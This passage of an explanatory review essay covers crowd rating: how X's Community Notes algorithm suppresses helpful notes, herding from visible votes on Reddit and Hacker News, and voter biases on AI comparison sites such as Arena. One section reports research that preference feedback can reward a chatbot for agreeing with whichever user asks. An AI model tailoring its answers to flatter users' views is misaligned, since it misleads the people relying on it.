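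The two main error rates reported are the *suppression rate*, the share of helpful notes that the algorithm doesn't publish, and the *pollution rate*, the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

In the easiest test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The suppression rate was 1.3% and the pollution rate was 7%. So the algorithm's logic is sound when it has plenty of data and honest, unpolarised raters.

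Real contributors rate only a tiny fraction of notes. The main simulations therefore had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, which cover less than 1% of the possible rater-note pairs. The researchers copied X's uneven spread of ratings, with an average of 92 per note, and tuned the model to X's mix of answers, in which 59.6% of ratings are Helpful and 37.4% are Not Helpful.

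The errors were now much larger. The results section reports a suppression rate above 40% in every sparse condition tested with honest raters, but the discussion section gives 30–40% for the baseline, which has no political polarisation and no tendency to rate one's own side. The paper also gives two different values for how widely viewpoints vary in the baseline, 0.25 and 0.5, which may partly explain the inconsistency. Either way, the simulated system withheld roughly a third or more of the helpful notes even under fairly favourable conditions.

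The suppression rate rose above 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. A Helpful rating is weaker evidence when it might come from someone who calls nearly everything helpful. With few ratings per note, the algorithm has difficulty distinguishing a good note from one that happened to get generous raters.

Political polarisation had more mixed effects. When the notes themselves were strongly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful by the simulation's standard. Polarised raters, however, lowered the pollution rate. Both kinds of error rose when people mainly rated notes from their own side and fell when they mainly rated notes from the other side. This is to be expected in a bridging system, where the most informative ratings of a note come from people who had reason to dislike it.

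*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) uses the full public record from 2021 to 2025 to show that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. These heavy raters are more selective about what they rate and considerably more polarised than contributors as a whole.

### Why a cautious system can look accurate

Most of the algorithm's decisions in the simulation were correct, despite the high suppression rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes deserve publication, and the algorithm publishes 100 of them along with ten unhelpful notes. It withholds the other 100 helpful notes and 790 unhelpful ones, so 890 of its 1,000 decisions are correct.

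The system made the right decision on 890 notes, or 89%. Only 9% of the published notes are unhelpful, and only 11% of the hidden ones are helpful. But half of the helpful notes were never published. The overall figure looks good because a large number of the notes were unhelpful and the system correctly hid them.

In Truong and colleagues' baseline, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than they would have been under perfect selection. Most people see only the published notes, so they would have little reason to suspect a problem.

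### How far the simulation applies to X

An obvious objection is that X doesn't run the core model on its own. The researchers set out to test the core version, according to their code page, *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*. Their simulated notes have no text, so the topic models can't run. The simulated raters don't mark notes as incorrect or abusive, so the checks that use those marks can't run either. Every rating arrives a millisecond after the note, so the filter on raters treats them all as valid.

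This affects some results more than others. The check on "Incorrect" marks can only make publication harder, so it could reduce pollution but wouldn't get a suppressed note published. The topic models and the newer scoring method could make publication easier. X introduced the newer method partly to show more notes, so the suppression rate is probably the first figure that will go out of date.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the simulated raters follow the same formula that the algorithm assumes, with political views placed on a single line. Real people may also divide by age, religion or nationality. The algorithm still often fails the simulation, which Truong and colleagues call the most basic test it should pass.

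The size of the failure is less certain. Many different combinations of settings reproduce X's mix of ratings, and the study had no direct measure of how much real raters vary in leniency. The 80% figure therefore describes what would happen if they varied a lot. The sparse simulations also had a wider range of note quality than the easy test, so some of the extra error may come from that instead of the missing ratings. Helpful notes here are those whose true values would pass X's publication rule, so a note with a true helpfulness of 0.41 and an estimate of 0.39 counts as suppressed, even though losing it would matter little.

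Evidence from X suggests that suppression is a problem, at least for political notes. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reviewed the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 US elections that had the most votes. It judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. Some of the posts without a published note falsely claimed that the 2020 election was stolen. The review can't establish a suppression rate for X as a whole, because it covered a small sample of unusually contested notes and the reviewers worked for a think tank that campaigns against disinformation. It does show that a large number of ratings isn't enough to get a note published when raters disagree.

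Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reach a similar conclusion from 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. In their title, they attribute the problem to the design, because a system that requires support from both sides will moderate polarising content too little. The algorithm isn't quite making a mistake. If a clear majority of one side sincerely finds an accurate note unhelpful, the algorithm has measured their opinion correctly, but that opinion is a poor guide to accuracy.

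### What published notes achieve

The notes that do appear are mostly accurate. de la Fuente and colleagues cite a study that found notes on vaccine misinformation accurate 97% of the time. They also examined 50 of the notes that received the most "helpful" ratings. Most used neutral language, more than three-quarters were easy to understand and addressed the post's claim, and 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. Both results are limited, because notes on vaccines can link to a large body of medical evidence and the 50 notes were chosen for their high ratings rather than at random.

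Note authorship has also changed since then. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, so older accuracy figures may not describe the notes readers now see.

Notes also slow the spread of the posts they appear on. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. Because posts that get a note differ from posts that don't, they compared each post that had a published note with a combination of similar posts that had been spreading in the same way but had no note. After a note appeared, the post got about 46% fewer reposts and about 44% fewer likes than the comparison.

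Notes reduced reposts by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happens before the note arrives. Truong and colleagues describe the wider evidence on spread as a weak consensus, with more doubt about the effect early in a post's life and on posts from influential users. The effect of a visible note seems fairly well established, but multiplying it by the number of misleading posts on X would overstate the total effect, because most of those posts never get a note.

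Readers also seem to accept the notes. de la Fuente and colleagues found trust in them across the political spectrum, including among some people whose own posts had received one. They suggest that confidence in the system could fall if X published more notes on divisive subjects. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Do Republicans share more falsehoods?

If bridging removes partisan bias, published notes should show which side posts more misleading content. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) made this argument in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (*PNAS*). They found that contributors flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They did not find meaningfully more Republicans than Democrats among X's users, which could have explained the gap. Since a note needs support from people with different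 viewpoints, they concluded that biased raters couldn't explain it either.

The argument is strong as far as ratings go. The algorithm is designed to discount one-sided support, so left-wing raters alone probably could not push through so many notes on Republican posts. The argument also avoids the usual complaint that professional fact-checkers lean left. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at about three times the rate of Democratic ones, so two quite different methods found a partisan difference in the same direction.

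But bridging only works on notes that somebody has written. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each publish 10,000 equally misleading posts. Contributors write notes on 2,300 of the Republican posts and 1,000 of the Democratic ones, and the algorithm publishes a tenth of the notes in each group. Republican posts then get 230 published notes and Democratic posts get 100, even though both sides misled people equally often. All 330 notes could still be accurate and have support from both sides.

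Something like this could happen on X, because contributors choose which posts to target and tend to choose the other side's. Whether it does depends on how many active writers each side has and how hard they look. Chuai and colleagues point out that contributors more often write notes on Republican posts, while people who use X's button to request a note disproportionately choose Democratic ones. They leave open whether such gaps come from biased selection or from real differences in misinformation.

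A smaller problem is that the algorithm has no outside measure of the political centre, so the ratings alone don't fix the zero point of the viewpoint scale. Suppose every rater's viewpoint in the earlier example moves down by 0.2, which puts side A at 0.6 and side B at −1.0. If note two's helpfulness also rises from 0.33 to 0.455, the formula predicts the same ratings for it as before. The note still fails because its viewpoint is 0.625, but the same shift could move a less one-sided note over the threshold. In practice the penalties decide where zero falls, and the result depends on who contributes and what notes they write. A lopsided group of contributors could therefore shift the balance a little, although this seems unlikely to produce a gap as large as 2.3 to 1.

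The *PNAS* result is good evidence that many more Republican than Democratic posts received notes that people on both sides accepted. It shows that Republicans share 2.3 times as much misinformation only if we assume that contributors searched both sides' posts equally thoroughly. A test could give contributors a random sample of posts from each party and count how many notes pass. Contributors would then no longer choose which posts to check, a choice that bridging doesn't correct for.

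### Working with someone from the other party

Bridging brings the two sides together only after a note is written. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether it helps to bring people together while they are writing, and whether it matters if they know each other's politics.

One study recruited 432 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person first wrote a note alone about one of 40 political posts, half of them pro-Democrat and half pro-Republican. They then had to agree on a joint note in a chat with a partner from the same party or the other party. Some pairs had nicknames that showed their party, such as "Democrat 1" and "Republican 2", while others were just "Participant 1" and "Participant 2". Afterwards, 805 Democrats and 805 Republicans rated the notes for helpfulness,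 as did three doctoral students from outside the United States, who served as experts.

The experts rated notes written jointly as more helpful than notes by individuals. On Republican posts, politically mixed pairs improved their notes more than pairs of Republicans did, but on Democratic posts the political make-up of the pair made no clear difference.

Showing people their partner's party reduced the benefit of working together. Experts, Democratic raters and Republican raters all saw the same drop. Some pairs wrote a joint note that was slightly worse than their separate ones. Juncosa and colleagues suggest that people who know their partner's party start with assumptions about that person's character or motives, which makes open discussion harder.

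The comparison between named and neutral pairs is more convincing than the evidence that teamwork itself helps, because the researchers assigned the nicknames at random. Everyone wrote alone first and then with a partner, so some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt at the same post.

The experiment varied what note writers knew about each other, not what raters knew about the writers, so it is only indirect evidence of how raters would react to a party label. Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors marked down notes from the other side, which is a separate reason to expect such a label to do harm. Community Notes gives its contributors aliases, so raters have to guess a writer's politics from the note. Adding profile pictures, party badges or links to personal accounts would make that guess much easier.

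## How much does visibility decide what a crowd rates, and how?

Bridging can only weigh the ratings people give, and people can only rate what they see. Displaying a score can also change how the next person votes, and publishing a verdict, such as a community note, brings in new raters who may disagree with the earlier ones. All three effects can change an item's score even if the item stays the same.

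### Page one and page two

Hacker News is a link-sharing site for people interested in programming and technology. Users can upvote stories but not downvote them, and the main list shows 30 stories to a page. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded each story's votes and position every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. To compare similar stories, Stoddard selected those that joined the main list with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Their starting positions depended mainly on how strong the other stories on the list were.

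Stories that started on page one had a median final score of 35, compared with 5 for page two and 4 for page three. Few visitors turn to the second page, so a story that starts there has little chance to collect votes. Stories submitted at a quiet hour may face weaker competition and a different audience, so this wasn't a true experiment, but a large gap remained after Stoddard adjusted for the time and day of submission.

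Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, studied how a post's position relates to what people do on Reddit. For a year from August 2015, 309 volunteers let a browser extension record their clicks and votes. They were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Some of that gap must reflect quality, since posts reach the top partly because people like them. Browsing also fell sharply between the 25th post and the 26th, where Reddit's first page ended. This is better evidence that position matters, because there is little reason to expect the 26th post to be much worse than the 25th.

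The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the post or its comments. In those cases they were mostly judging a headline. A few very active users may have raised that figure, but nearly a third of the participants who voted rarely looked inside a post first.

### Can popularity still track quality?

If position matters this much, the most popular items might not be the best ones. Stoddard tested this by estimating how many votes each story would have received if equal numbers of people had seen every story and nobody had seen its score. The method uses the fact that stories move up and down the list, so the same story collects votes in several positions. The model is:

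expected votes in ten minutes = e^(position + quality + *a* × age + *b* × log of current score)

Each term in the exponent multiplies the number of votes, so removing the effect of position is much like dividing flags by views. A story with few votes on page two can then score higher than one with many votes on page one.

Popularity tracked this estimate of quality better than Stoddard expected. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. Mediocre stories rarely ended up among the most popular.

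However, the estimate only works for stories that received a reasonable number of votes. Users submitted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main list. The good correlation therefore doesn't show how many good stories went unnoticed. Stoddard cites research by Gilbert which found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts, often of images that had no success the first time. Reposting gets some good material noticed, but it also confirms that the lack of votes the first time was a poor measure of quality.

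### One random vote

A comment with many upvotes may be good, or people may be following the earlier votes. To separate the two, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at an unnamed news-discussion site. They assigned each new comment at random to receive one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote, so the three groups should have been equally good on average.

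A fake upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely, in relative terms, to upvote it. If 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted the comment, the fake vote would raise that to 6.6%. The advantage built up over time, and comments with a fake upvote finished with ratings 25% higher on average. According to MIT News, they were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

Fake downvotes, by contrast, led some people to add more downvotes but others to upvote the comment, apparently to correct a score they thought was unfair. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a short summary of the work, that these reactions cancelled out, so the fake downvotes had no lasting effect on the average score.

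A visible score could affect the result by attracting more voters or by changing how people vote. Both kinds of fake vote led more people to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that fake upvotes attracted especially positive voters. The share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from the score changing how people voted.

Fake upvotes led to herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics, IT, general news or "fun". The effect also depended on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy of the person voting. Duncan Watts, a researcher who had studied social influence, wondered whether the upward bias was specific to this site, where people tended to upvote anyway.

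### One set of songs in nine worlds

Watts had earlier studied herding in music with Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds, in a 2006 experiment that Stoddard reanalyses. Visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight, it ranked the songs by the number of downloads in that world and showed the counts. In the ninth, it put the songs in random order and hid the counts, so downloads there measured how much people liked each song when they couldn't see what others had chosen.

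A song could top the downloads in one world and attract little interest in another, so quality alone did not decide success. Better songs did better on average, but only the very best and worst had fairly predictable results. Stoddard puts the correlation between a song's quality and its popularity at 0.57, near the bottom of the range for Reddit and Hacker News.

Popular songs had both a better position and a higher download count, so the main comparison can't show which one mattered. A later analysis by Krumme and colleagues found that other people's downloads influenced which songs visitors chose to play, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. So the crowd mostly directed people's attention in the music market, but on the news site it also changed some of their votes. This may be because people form their own opinion of a song by listening to it, while people voting on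 a comment take only a second and can easily follow the score beside it.

### The same trick on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) tested the effect of random votes on Reddit, where votes affect both a post or comment's visible score and its position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software regularly picked a new post and a new comment, waited up to an hour, and gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and removed their own votes. Their tables cover 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, although the paper's introduction gives a higher figure for comments.

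| Where the fake vote went | How the site ordered items | Final score after one upvote | Final score after one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | By time | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | By votes and age | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | By votes, among replies to the same item | No significant change in the average | 37% lower |

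The clearest disagreement is about downvotes on comments. Users corrected them on the unnamed site, but on Reddit their effect lasted. Glenski and Weninger suggest this is because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion one downvote may push a comment out of sight. The users who might have corrected the score would then never see it. On a site that orders comments by time, a downvoted comment stays where it was. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers couldn't test it because they didn't record where each comment stood in its thread.

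The upvote results also depend heavily on a small number of high-scoring items. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. A post with a fake upvote was 7.9% more likely than an untouched one to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. A fake upvote did not significantly change the average score of comments, but tests that compared the full distribution of scores found a small advantage.

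Fake votes on comments mattered less when they came half an hour or an hour late, while late votes on posts still had nearly their full effect. Results also differed between communities, with upvotes making a significant difference in 22% of the 500 that the researchers checked. All of these experiments are more than ten years old, so the exact percentages may not hold on today's platforms. Users can easily miss these effects. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

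### What happens after a note appears

A published community note also shows people what the crowd has decided. X keeps collecting ratings after it displays a note, and takes the note down if its score falls too far. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Of these, 43,782 (10%) appeared on a post, and X later withdrew 13,202 (30.2%) of the displayed notes.

To find out whether display itself changed the ratings, the researchers used an *interrupted time series*. This method follows something over time, works out its trend before an event, and checks whether it departs from that trend afterwards. They counted each note's ratings in 15-minute intervals, from four hours before display to four hours after. In outline, the model is:

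ratings = starting level + trend × time + jump at display + change in trend × time since display

Suppose a note gets 10, 11 and 12 ratings in the last three intervals before it appears. The trend predicts 13 in the next interval. If it gets 18 instead, that is five ratings, or 38%, above the prediction. Because the method compares each note with its own past, permanent differences between notes, such as their topic, can't explain the jump.

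The actual jump averaged 39.3%, but it was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed. Most of the new ratings were positive, so the disappearances seem odd until you split the raters by viewpoint.

Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's writer. They classed raters as similar if they had usually agreed with the writer about other notes, and as opposed if they had usually disagreed. For each group, they subtracted unhelpful ratings from helpful ones in each 15-minute interval. The table shows how much this difference jumped when notes were displayed.

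| Raters | Share of ratings in the eight hours | Jump for notes that stayed | Jump for notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the writer | 26.5% | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Neither similar nor opposed | 65.6% | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Opposed to the writer | 7.9% | −0.011 | −0.083 |

These numbers are small. If the jump lasted for the full four hours, a note that later disappeared would have gained about nine extra net helpful ratings from the first two groups and lost only about 1.3 from opposed raters. Under a simple vote count, this would have made the note more likely to stay up. But the scoring formula depends on agreement across viewpoints, and a note has few ratings from opposed raters, so one or two more unhelpful ones can stop it from being shown.

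When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opposed raters gave after the notes were displayed, the helpfulness scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. This confirms that those ratings mattered, but it is weak evidence of whether they were justified, because leaving out the harshest critics would raise a bad note's score too.

### How far to trust the jump

An interrupted time series has no comparison group, so anything else that changes when a note is displayed can look like an effect of displaying it. For example, if a post goes viral, the new audience may supply both the ratings that get its note approved and the rush of ratings that follows.

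X also displays a note when its score crosses a threshold rather than at a random moment, which often means that opposed raters have just rated it unusually well. Some of that will be luck, so the next few opposed raters will probably rate it lower even if display has no effect. This could explain part of the drop in their ratings. Comparing the notes that stayed with those that disappeared makes the problem worse, because bad ratings from opposed raters are one of the main reasons that notes disappear. X could measure the effect of display more reliably by holding back a random selection of approved notes for a few hours and comparing their ratings with those of notes it displayed immediately.

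Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because they are poor. They point out that opposed raters turned against notes citing high-quality sources, and that the overall response to displayed notes was positive. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. They also say their data can't separate personal bias, honest partisan disagreement and organised manipulation.

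With the other measured factors held equal, the odds of a note disappearing were about 18% higher on political posts and 22% higher on posts by verified accounts, but about 31% lower on science posts. Notes disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

### Which posts attract a correction

All of this happens only after somebody decides that a post needs a note. Research that Chuai and colleagues review shows that fact-checking increases sharply around major events such as elections and the COVID-19 pandemic. Community Notes contributors also focus more on large, influential accounts than the professional fact-checkers at Snopes do. This makes some sense, since a falsehood from a large account can mislead more people. But notes on posts by accounts with many followers are more likely to disappear, so much of the contributors' effort goes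 into notes that are less likely to last.

The posts that get the most notes aren't always the most important. Poynter (2024) looked at notes around the 2024 US election and found that claims about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial, got the most notes. False claims about bias at technology companies came next. Poynter considered both topics less sensitive than reports of problems at polling places.

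Note requesters lean towards Democratic posts, while note writers lean towards Republican ones. Requesters may gain influence as AI systems write more of the notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta describes an AI note writer that watches for requests about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts a correction. DiResta approves each draft before it goes to human raters. Because a bot like this chooses posts from requests, it could replace the writers' bias in choosing posts with the requesters' bias. DiResta also found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate AI-written notes.

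Notes also usually appear late. ISD, the think tank where de la Fuente and colleagues did their review, found that helpful notes appeared a median of more than 15 hours after the misleading post. Most people who see a post do so in its first few hours. When Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the United States in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. On Yahoo Answers, by contrast, users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes. One person can flag a post, but a note needs a writer, a source and enough helpful ratings from people who usually disagree.

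DiResta's bot was also delayed because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so it often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official had already published. When a rumour is new, somebody has to investigate it before there is anything to cite.

### What the coverage figures count

Several groups have measured how many false posts carry a visible note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that tracks online speech, did this for X before the 2024 US election, as Fortune (2024) reported. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, did the same for the 2026 midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) cover its findings. For *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than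 fact-checking* (2026), the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis checked for visible notes on posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025.

| Who counted | What the total counts | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | 283 posts on X that it judged misleading about the US elections | 26% (counting accurate notes) |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | Posts on X that spread false midterm claims | 6.9% |
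| NewsGuard, October 2026 | 27 false midterm claims, each spread by one or more posts | 15% (4 claims) |
| Mantzarlis, September 2026 | Posts on X that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked | 20.5% |
| Mantzarlis, September 2026 | Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked | 3.0% |

NewsGuard reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims, but that is the percentage of posts without a note. Thirteen posts had one, which implies a total of 188 or 189. Of the 27 separate falsehoods, 23 (85%) had no note on any of the posts examined. A falsehood that appears in 20 posts counts 20 times in the first percentage and once in the second. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts had a note.

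The table's figures of 26% for 2024 and 6.9% for 2026 don't establish a decline, because the two organisations chose their posts in different ways and neither sample represents all the election falsehoods on X. The comparison between X and Instagram is fairer because the same news agency, AFP, picked the posts on both platforms, though its choices still reflect what professional fact-checkers consider worth debunking. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as its former US fact-checking programme labelled, and that its system is younger than X's. Both claims are compatible with the 3.0% figure, because Meta's contributors may be writing notes on other posts.

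A later count supports that reading. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November 2026. An AI model sorted them by topic, and Mantzarlis agreed with it on 90% of those he checked by hand. About a quarter, 1,669 notes, were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to bar fact-checkers from flagging, but many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. The count includes only displayed notes, so it can't show what share of false posts lacked one.

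A post that many people have noticed can also go without a note because raters disagree. In June 2026, a false claim went viral on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a new batch. As DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, contributors proposed fifty notes on it, and X displayed none because raters couldn't agree. More attention would probably not have helped.

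On X, researchers can tell these cases apart because the company also publishes rejected notes and their ratings. Meta publishes only a dashboard of about 40 recent helpful notes, and the data feed behind it seems to contain the rest of that day's displayed notes. Outsiders can see that 97% of the Instagram posts AFP debunked show no note, but not how many of those posts had a proposed note that hadn't yet received enough votes.

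## Do people who compare AI answers show the same biases?

Arena, the public site where visitors compare anonymous AI models, avoids two of the problems that visibility causes on Reddit and Hacker News. Voters don't see a running score, so they can't follow earlier votes. Each answer is newly written for one visitor, so it can't move up a page by collecting upvotes. But if most voters prefer long, neatly formatted answers, models that write them will still rank higher.

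### From anonymous votes to a ranking

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and by June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear.

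Arena scores models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, because a simple count of wins would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. With this formula, a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. Developers use the same formula for reward models, but they score each answer, while Arena scores each model. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

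Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, according to the site's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). It reweights the votes to account for this, so being shown more often mainly makes a model's score more precise rather than higher.

An answer's position on the page can still affect votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters there favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its formula for each bias. The company bias is more serious because it helps particular models, whereas every model benefits equally often from the preference for the left if the site assigns sides at random.

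### Longer answers and bold text

For *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people to compare the chatbots' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% of the time when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Many of the short answers were poor, which seems to explain this better than careless voting does. The researchers counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. The lowest-rated chatbot gave answers of under 150 characters about a fifth of the time. The researchers later gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens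 (words or parts of words), and it closed most of its gap with the chip company NVIDIA's version of the same model, even after an adjustment for style. Another chatbot also improved a lot without writing longer answers.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena, to try to separate the effect of an answer's style from that of the model that wrote it. After they controlled for the models and other features of style, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, a typical gap, had 11% higher odds of winning. Against an equal opponent, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. A one-standard-deviation gap in length raised the odds by about 8%, and one in variety of vocabulary raised them by 17%.

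These effects are small for a single vote but consistent enough to affect a ranking. Their size also depends on the situation. Extra length raised the odds by 45% in battles with shorter answers and by 6% in battles with longer ones. Bold text raised the odds by 16% when people voted after one question, but by only 3% when they had continued the conversation. Formatting may matter most at first glance. However, users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways.

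The preference for length nearly disappears in *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by language models. Its annotators judged answers against detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the longer answer won in only 51% of comparisons. This suggests that clear criteria may help, but the answers were also short and had little formatting. An experiment would have to change one of these at a time to show which mattered.

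### How Arena adjusts for style

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction that has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. It covers the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + c × length difference)

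The only new term is the last one. The computer estimates *c*, the effect of length, from the votes at the same time as the two models' scores, *a* and *b*. The length difference is relative:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a relative length difference of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Arena then converts these relative differences to standard deviations.

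The 2024 estimate of *c* was 0.249. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 0.41 inside the logistic function. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.16, or a win rate of 54%. Adjusting for length cuts A's lead on the leaderboard from about 70 points to 27.

When Arena introduced the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features, but that isn't always the case. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, lists and bold text had larger estimated effects than length. In the second round, length had the largest effect and bold text had none.

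The correction assumes that a feature has the same effect in every conversation, which the French results contradict. It also treats any association between length and votes as an effect of style. It estimates this effect mainly by comparing battles in which the same model wrote relatively longer or shorter answers. But an answer may be longer because there is more to explain. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If voters reward the reasoning, the correction removes some of the credit the model received for it.

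Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting for formatting brought the French ranking closer to seven tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. The unadjusted ranking agreed slightly better with all seven, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Style adjustment can still greatly change an individual model's rank. On the site's live leaderboard, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right until someone runs an experiment that changes only the formatting of an answer, not its content.

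### Tone and agreement

Tone is harder to measure than bold text. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended Arena's method to the number of emoji and to sentiment, which they rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They warn that positive answers may also be better. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzed pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers expressed slightly more joy and love, but sentiment by itself had only a limited influence.

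These studies largely don't measure the effect of a confident tone. None of Arena's adjustments would detect a model giving the wrong date for a battle in a confident, neutral sentence with no emoji. *compar:IA* (2026), by the French site's researchers, lists tone among the cues that voters may rely on if they don't read both answers carefully, and suggests that a faster answer may seem more reliable. Both effects are plausible but have not been measured.

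*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers matching their own views. On Community Notes, left-wing and right-wing raters judge the same note, so their biases can partly cancel out. But a chatbot can agree with a left-wing user in one conversation and a right-wing user in the next. If both rate those answers highly, their combined feedback rewards agreeing with whoever is asking.

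### Opinions made up on the spot

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether they do before averaging their ratings. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political questions months apart.

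Ghafouri and colleagues place people's responses on a spectrum from no opinion to genuine preference, with a separate category for mistakes in the task. Their examples come from people who gave the same AI reply different scores on different occasions.

| Type of response | Example, scored out of 100 | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
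| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artefact: the task has gone wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

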